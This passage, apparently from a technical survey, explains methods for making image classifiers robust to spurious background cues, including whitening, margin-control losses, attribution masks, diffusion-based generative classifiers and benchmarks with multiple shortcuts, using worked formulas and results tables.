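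This comparison fixed ERM's weight decay at 0.0001 but tuned group DRO's weight decay, learning rate and constant C. The gap between them before refitting therefore overstates what group DRO adds. Tuned ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds without refitting in the search by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. After refitting, untuned ERM is within two points of group DRO on all three datasets.

Most of the useful features for Waterbirds come from pretraining. A ResNet50 that had not been fine-tuned on Waterbirds training images reached 88.2% with a new last layer, so weight decay during fine-tuning could change little. This may not hold for networks trained from scratch, which weren't competitive on Waterbirds even after refitting. A better pretrained network helped more than any penalty strength. ERM followed by refitting reached 97.2% with ConvNeXt Large, which was pretrained on a larger version of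 ImageNet.

### Whitening the features

DFR needs to know which images show a waterbird on land. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) rescale the features instead of changing the training data. A linear probe is a linear classifier on the features of a frozen network, and practitioners usually fit it with cross-entropy and an L2 penalty.

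The penalty treats features differently depending on how much they vary. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 5 along one direction and 0.2 along another. To contribute a spread of 1 to the score, the first direction needs a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 5. The squared weights are 0.04 and 25, so using the second direction costs 625 times as much. In general, if sⱼ² is the variance along direction j and vⱼ is the spread it contributes to the score, the penalty is

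λ Σⱼ vⱼ² / sⱼ²

Whitening removes this preference. It centres the features, rotates them so that they are uncorrelated, and divides each by its standard deviation. The penalty then becomes λ Σⱼ vⱼ², which penalises every direction equally.

Whitening does not make the classifier ignore the shortcut completely. Holstege and colleagues analyse simulated data in which the core feature and the shortcut both carry noise of variance σ², and the shortcut's attribute has a correlation of ρ with the label. They take the max-margin classifier on whitened data, with more noise inputs than examples. In a large sample, their formulas for the two weights imply that the shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to the core feature's, is

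ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²)

The ratio no longer depends on the shortcut's scale, B, which in the model of Puli and colleagues let the classifier use the shortcut with a small weight. With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.02, so the classifier barely uses the shortcut, but with σ = 1 it is 0.59. Whitening works well here only if the core feature is reliable.

On Waterbirds, whitening the features of a fine-tuned ResNet50 raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 13.5 points over ten networks. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the shortcut (negation words) may not be a high-variance feature. Standardisation, which rescales each feature but leaves their correlations unchanged, did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing on Waterbirds. Rescaling each input separately is enough when the shortcut occupies a single input, as in the synthetic data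 of Puli and colleagues, but a real network encodes the background across many features.

Holstege and colleagues tuned the probe's L2 penalty over 24 values for each kind of preprocessing, choosing by class-balanced accuracy, so whitening isn't just compensating for a badly chosen λ. They did not tune the underlying network's weight decay, which was 0.01 for Waterbirds and 0.0001 for CelebA. Their Waterbirds validation set keeps the training correlation and contains only 13 waterbirds on land, which makes the test more realistic than most but harder to compare with other studies.

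Whitening takes little compute and needs no group labels. The main practical difficulty is estimating the variances. When there are about as many features as examples, some directions seem to have almost no variance, and dividing by it inflates noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore use an estimator that corrects the variances. Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other datasets.

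### Controlling the margins

For centred features, the whitened penalty Σⱼ vⱼ² equals the average squared score on the training set, apart from a negligible correction. An L2 penalty on whitened features therefore penalises large scores. In a deep network the features change throughout training, so they can't be whitened once in advance, but the training loss can include a penalty on the scores.

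This is one of four margin-control losses that Puli and colleagues tested, following their theorem that a classifier with equal margins uses only the core feature when there are fewer inputs than examples. Let f be the score, m = yf the margin and ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) the two-class cross-entropy. The losses are:

- spectral decoupling: ℓ(m) + λf²
- marg-log: ℓ(m) + λ log(1 + f²)
- σ-damp: ℓ(m(1 − σ(m/T))), where σ is the sigmoid function and T a constant
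- σ-stitch: ℓ(m) up to a threshold u, and ℓ(2u − m) beyond it

Each loss falls as the margin grows, reaches a minimum and then rises. For spectral decoupling with λ = 0.1, the minimum is at a margin of about 1.18, which corresponds to a probability of 0.76. Once a waterbird on water reaches that margin, the network gains nothing by leaning on the water even more. For σ-damp the minimum is at 1.28T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the value that enters the logarithmic loss at that point and not the margin itself.)

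The margin-control losses need no group labels in training and take the same time per epoch as ERM, about 1 minute on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA. Just Train Twice, which trains one network to find the likely exceptions and a second to concentrate on them, took about 6 minutes on Waterbirds and 80 on CelebA.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. For results labelled "groups", Puli and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group validation accuracy. For those labelled "classes", they used only class-balanced accuracy.

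| Loss | Waterbirds, groups | Waterbirds, classes | CelebA, groups | CelebA, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% |
| marg-log | 78.2% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 74.2% |
| σ-damp | 78.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 70.8% |
| σ-stitch | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

All four losses beat ERM in every column. There were only two runs, though, and the 5-point gain of σ-stitch on Waterbirds is less than two standard errors. The gains are largest on CelebA without group labels, between 13 and 19 points, which is also where a method that needs no labels is most useful.

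Puli and colleagues tuned ERM's weight decay, but all four losses score below the 85.5% that ERM reached on Waterbirds in the wider search by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, which also varied the batch size and used a different optimiser. The results suggest that margin control beats ERM under the same small search. Nobody has run the losses in the wider search's setup, so it is unknown whether they would still beat ERM with the batch size of 4 that suited it best on Waterbirds. On CelebA, three of the four losses exceed the tuned ERM result of 79.7% by 1.4 to 3.1 points, which is within the spread of that baseline.

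### Marking the irrelevant regions

Whitening and margin control assume something about shortcuts in general, such as high variance or unequal margins. A person who knows where the object is can give the network more direct information. The usual form is a mask m for each training image, with a value of 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 on relevant ones. A method from 2017, "right for the right reasons" (RRR), adds a penalty on how strongly the score responds to the irrelevant pixels:

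cross-entropy + α‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here ∇ₓf(x) contains the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, α sets the strength of the guidance, and the last term is the ordinary L2 penalty.

RRR's weakness is that a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the score responds to the brightness z of a corner patch as max(0, z − 1). At z = 0.9 the derivative is zero, so RRR applies no penalty, but at z = 2 the patch adds 1 to the score. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalises the largest derivative within a distance ε of the image, changing only the masked pixels. With ε = 0.5 the search reaches z = 1.4, where the derivative is 1.

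The true maximum is intractable to compute for a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. Random sampling and a gradient-based search underestimate it. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take, gives an upper bound. The table shows worst-group accuracy on handwritten digits with a grey patch that reveals the label (Decoy MNIST), skin lesions where some benign cases have a coloured plaster (ISIC), and microscope images of plant leaves.

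| Dataset | ERM | RRR | Sampling | Search | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant leaves | 52.5% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The ERM baseline had no weight decay, so it is weaker than the ERM in most robustness papers. Ghitu and colleagues varied both the weight decay and the share of images with masks. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods, including RRR, dropped quickly when weight decay moved away from its best value, but hardly changed with the share of masks. Some runs used no masks, and without masks RRR is cross-entropy with an L2 penalty. Much of the gap between 22.4% and 85.4% may therefore come from the penalty. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that weight regularisation controls robustness in many earlier methods of this kind.

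The interval method used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, so it differed from ERM mainly in the guidance term. It reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 22.4% for ERM, and its accuracy collapsed only when no masks were available. On the harder skin-lesion version of the decoy test, weight decay was again one of the most important settings, alongside the strength of the guidance. If the L2 penalty is too strong there, it outweighs the guidance term and the masks have almost no effect on training.

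Masks take a lot of work to make, but masking 20% of the training images may be enough. The quality of the masks matters more than their number. Oversized masks did the most damage because they also covered part of the object, while undersized ones did little harm. The interval method's bounds also become loose in large networks, and its accuracy on Decoy MNIST fell sharply when the number of layers changed. The sampling and search versions scale to a pretrained ResNet18.

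Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, also use masks, but build them into cross-entropy. In networks such as ResNet50, each class score is a sum of contributions from the patches of a coarse grid over the image. For a competing class k, let cₖ(p) be the amount by which patch p favours the correct class over k. Ordinary cross-entropy is then

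log Σₖ exp(−Σₚ cₖ(p))

and the context-regularised version replaces −cₖ(p) with +|cₖ(p)| on every patch outside the object. Context now increases the loss whether it points to the right class or the wrong one.

In a two-class example, object patches favour the correct class by 1 and background patches favour it by 2. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.05 and would rise to 0.31 if the background contributed nothing, so training rewards use of the background. The context-regularised loss is 1.31 with the background and 0.31 without it, so training pushes the background's contribution towards zero. The penalty must use differences between classes because adding the same map to the contributions for every class changes no prediction. The network could therefore satisfy a penalty on single-class maps without changing what it relies on.

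The masks can be imprecise, can come from an existing segmentation model, and are needed only during training. Setpal and Liu report better robustness on Waterbirds, ImageNet and two other datasets. As motivation, they describe a ResNet50 whose accuracy falls from 98% on ordinary Waterbirds images to 41%, worse than guessing, when the background changes. That model is not a baseline with tuned weight decay, so its results are weak evidence of how much the new loss gains over a good ERM run.

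The loss is also likely to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs, because context helps identify the objects in them and a network that doesn't use it has less information. Pictures with the object removed are a useful check, because a network that relies on the object should do badly on them and one that relies on the background may not.

### Modelling the whole image

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once the background gives it the right answer. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, so it has to account for the bird as well as the water. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* does this with diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, the method adds random noise to it and has the network predict that noise twice, once given the label "waterbird" and once given "landbird". It repeats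 this many times and picks the class with the smaller average error.

The comparison trained every network from scratch:

| Dataset | ERM, ordinary | ERM, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

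"Shifted" means worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy at a new hospital on Camelyon17, and worst-region accuracy in later years on FMoW. The study tuned ERM's weight decay, trying four values with every combination of four learning rates and three network sizes. It chose the settings by class-balanced accuracy on ordinary validation images, without group labels.

ERM's 32.2% on Waterbirds is far below the results of other studies mainly because the network had no pretraining. The generative classifier benefited indirectly from pretraining, because it works on images compressed by a network that had been trained on other pictures. When the study replaced that network with a simple linear compression fitted only to the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. This is still almost twice ERM's accuracy, but the lead over ERM shrank by more than a third.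 On Camelyon17 the linear compression did better, so the pretrained network doesn't always help.

On CelebA, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people achieves most of the generative classifier's gain over ERM more easily. It reached 68.9%, half a point below the generative classifier. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier's results follow the same trend as those of ordinary classifiers, so its advantage there is higher accuracy overall. On CelebA it has effective robustness, meaning that it does better on the worst group than its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

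A linear version shows when the approach should work. Linear discriminant analysis models each class as a Gaussian and uses the weights Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the within-class covariance and μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. In the setting that Holstege and colleagues analyse, the max-margin classifier on whitened data has the same formula with the overall covariance in place of Σ. Both methods depend on a reliable core feature, as the similar formulas suggest. In the simulations of the generative study, discriminant analysis barely used the shortcut when the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15 around its class mean. When the standard deviation was 0.6, it did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

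The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The diffusion model has 395 million weights, about 15 times as many as a ResNet50, and takes about three days to train on one GPU. Classifying a Waterbirds image takes 200 passes through the network, 100 for each class. At the same rate, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes would need 100,000 passes per image, compared with one for a ResNet50.

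### When there is more than one shortcut

Waterbirds and CelebA each have one known shortcut, so a method can score well by removing only that one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars in each class have a matching background, such as an alley for urban cars or a forest road for country cars, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues match for 90.25% of the cars, exactly one matches for 9.5%, and neither matches for 0.25%. Li and colleagues found that methods that reduce reliance on one shortcut often increase reliance on the other.

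A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the label be +1 or −1, and give the background and the object the UrbanCars correlations. Add a core feature equal to the label plus noise of variance 1, which has the right sign on 84% of examples. Least squares with unlimited data gives these weights, together with the accuracy on images where only one cue is misleading:

| Model | Core weight | Background weight | Object weight | Misleading background | Misleading object |
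|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 84% | 84% |
| Cannot use the background | 0.16 | 0 | 0.76 | 100% | 0% |

When both cues are available, a misleading object and a correct background cancel out, so the core feature determines the prediction. Once the background cue is removed, the object outweighs the core feature almost every time. A test set that varied only the background would still show a perfect result. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal the change either, because both models have nearly zero accuracy on images where both cues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore report the drop in accuracy separately for an unusual background, an unusual object, and both together.

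ImageNet also contains an unplanned shortcut. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and networks learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a transparent watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the tested models' accuracy by 10.7 points on average. The comparison covers architectures, pretraining data and image distortions but does not isolate weight decay.

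Training on images with altered textures, which discourages reliance on texture, gave mixed results. The watermark lowered this network's overall accuracy by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, partly because the network was less accurate without the watermark. But the watermark raised accuracy on real cartons by 52 points instead of 40, which suggests that the network relied on it more. That 12-point difference is only six images, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

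Li and colleagues' own remedy alters each known shortcut in the training images, so it requires knowing the kinds of shortcut but not labelling every image. Masks can remove several shortcuts at once without anyone identifying them, as long as they all lie outside the object. For example, masking everything outside the car would remove both the forest road and the cow. It would not remove a watermark printed across a carton or a texture that belongs to the object itself.
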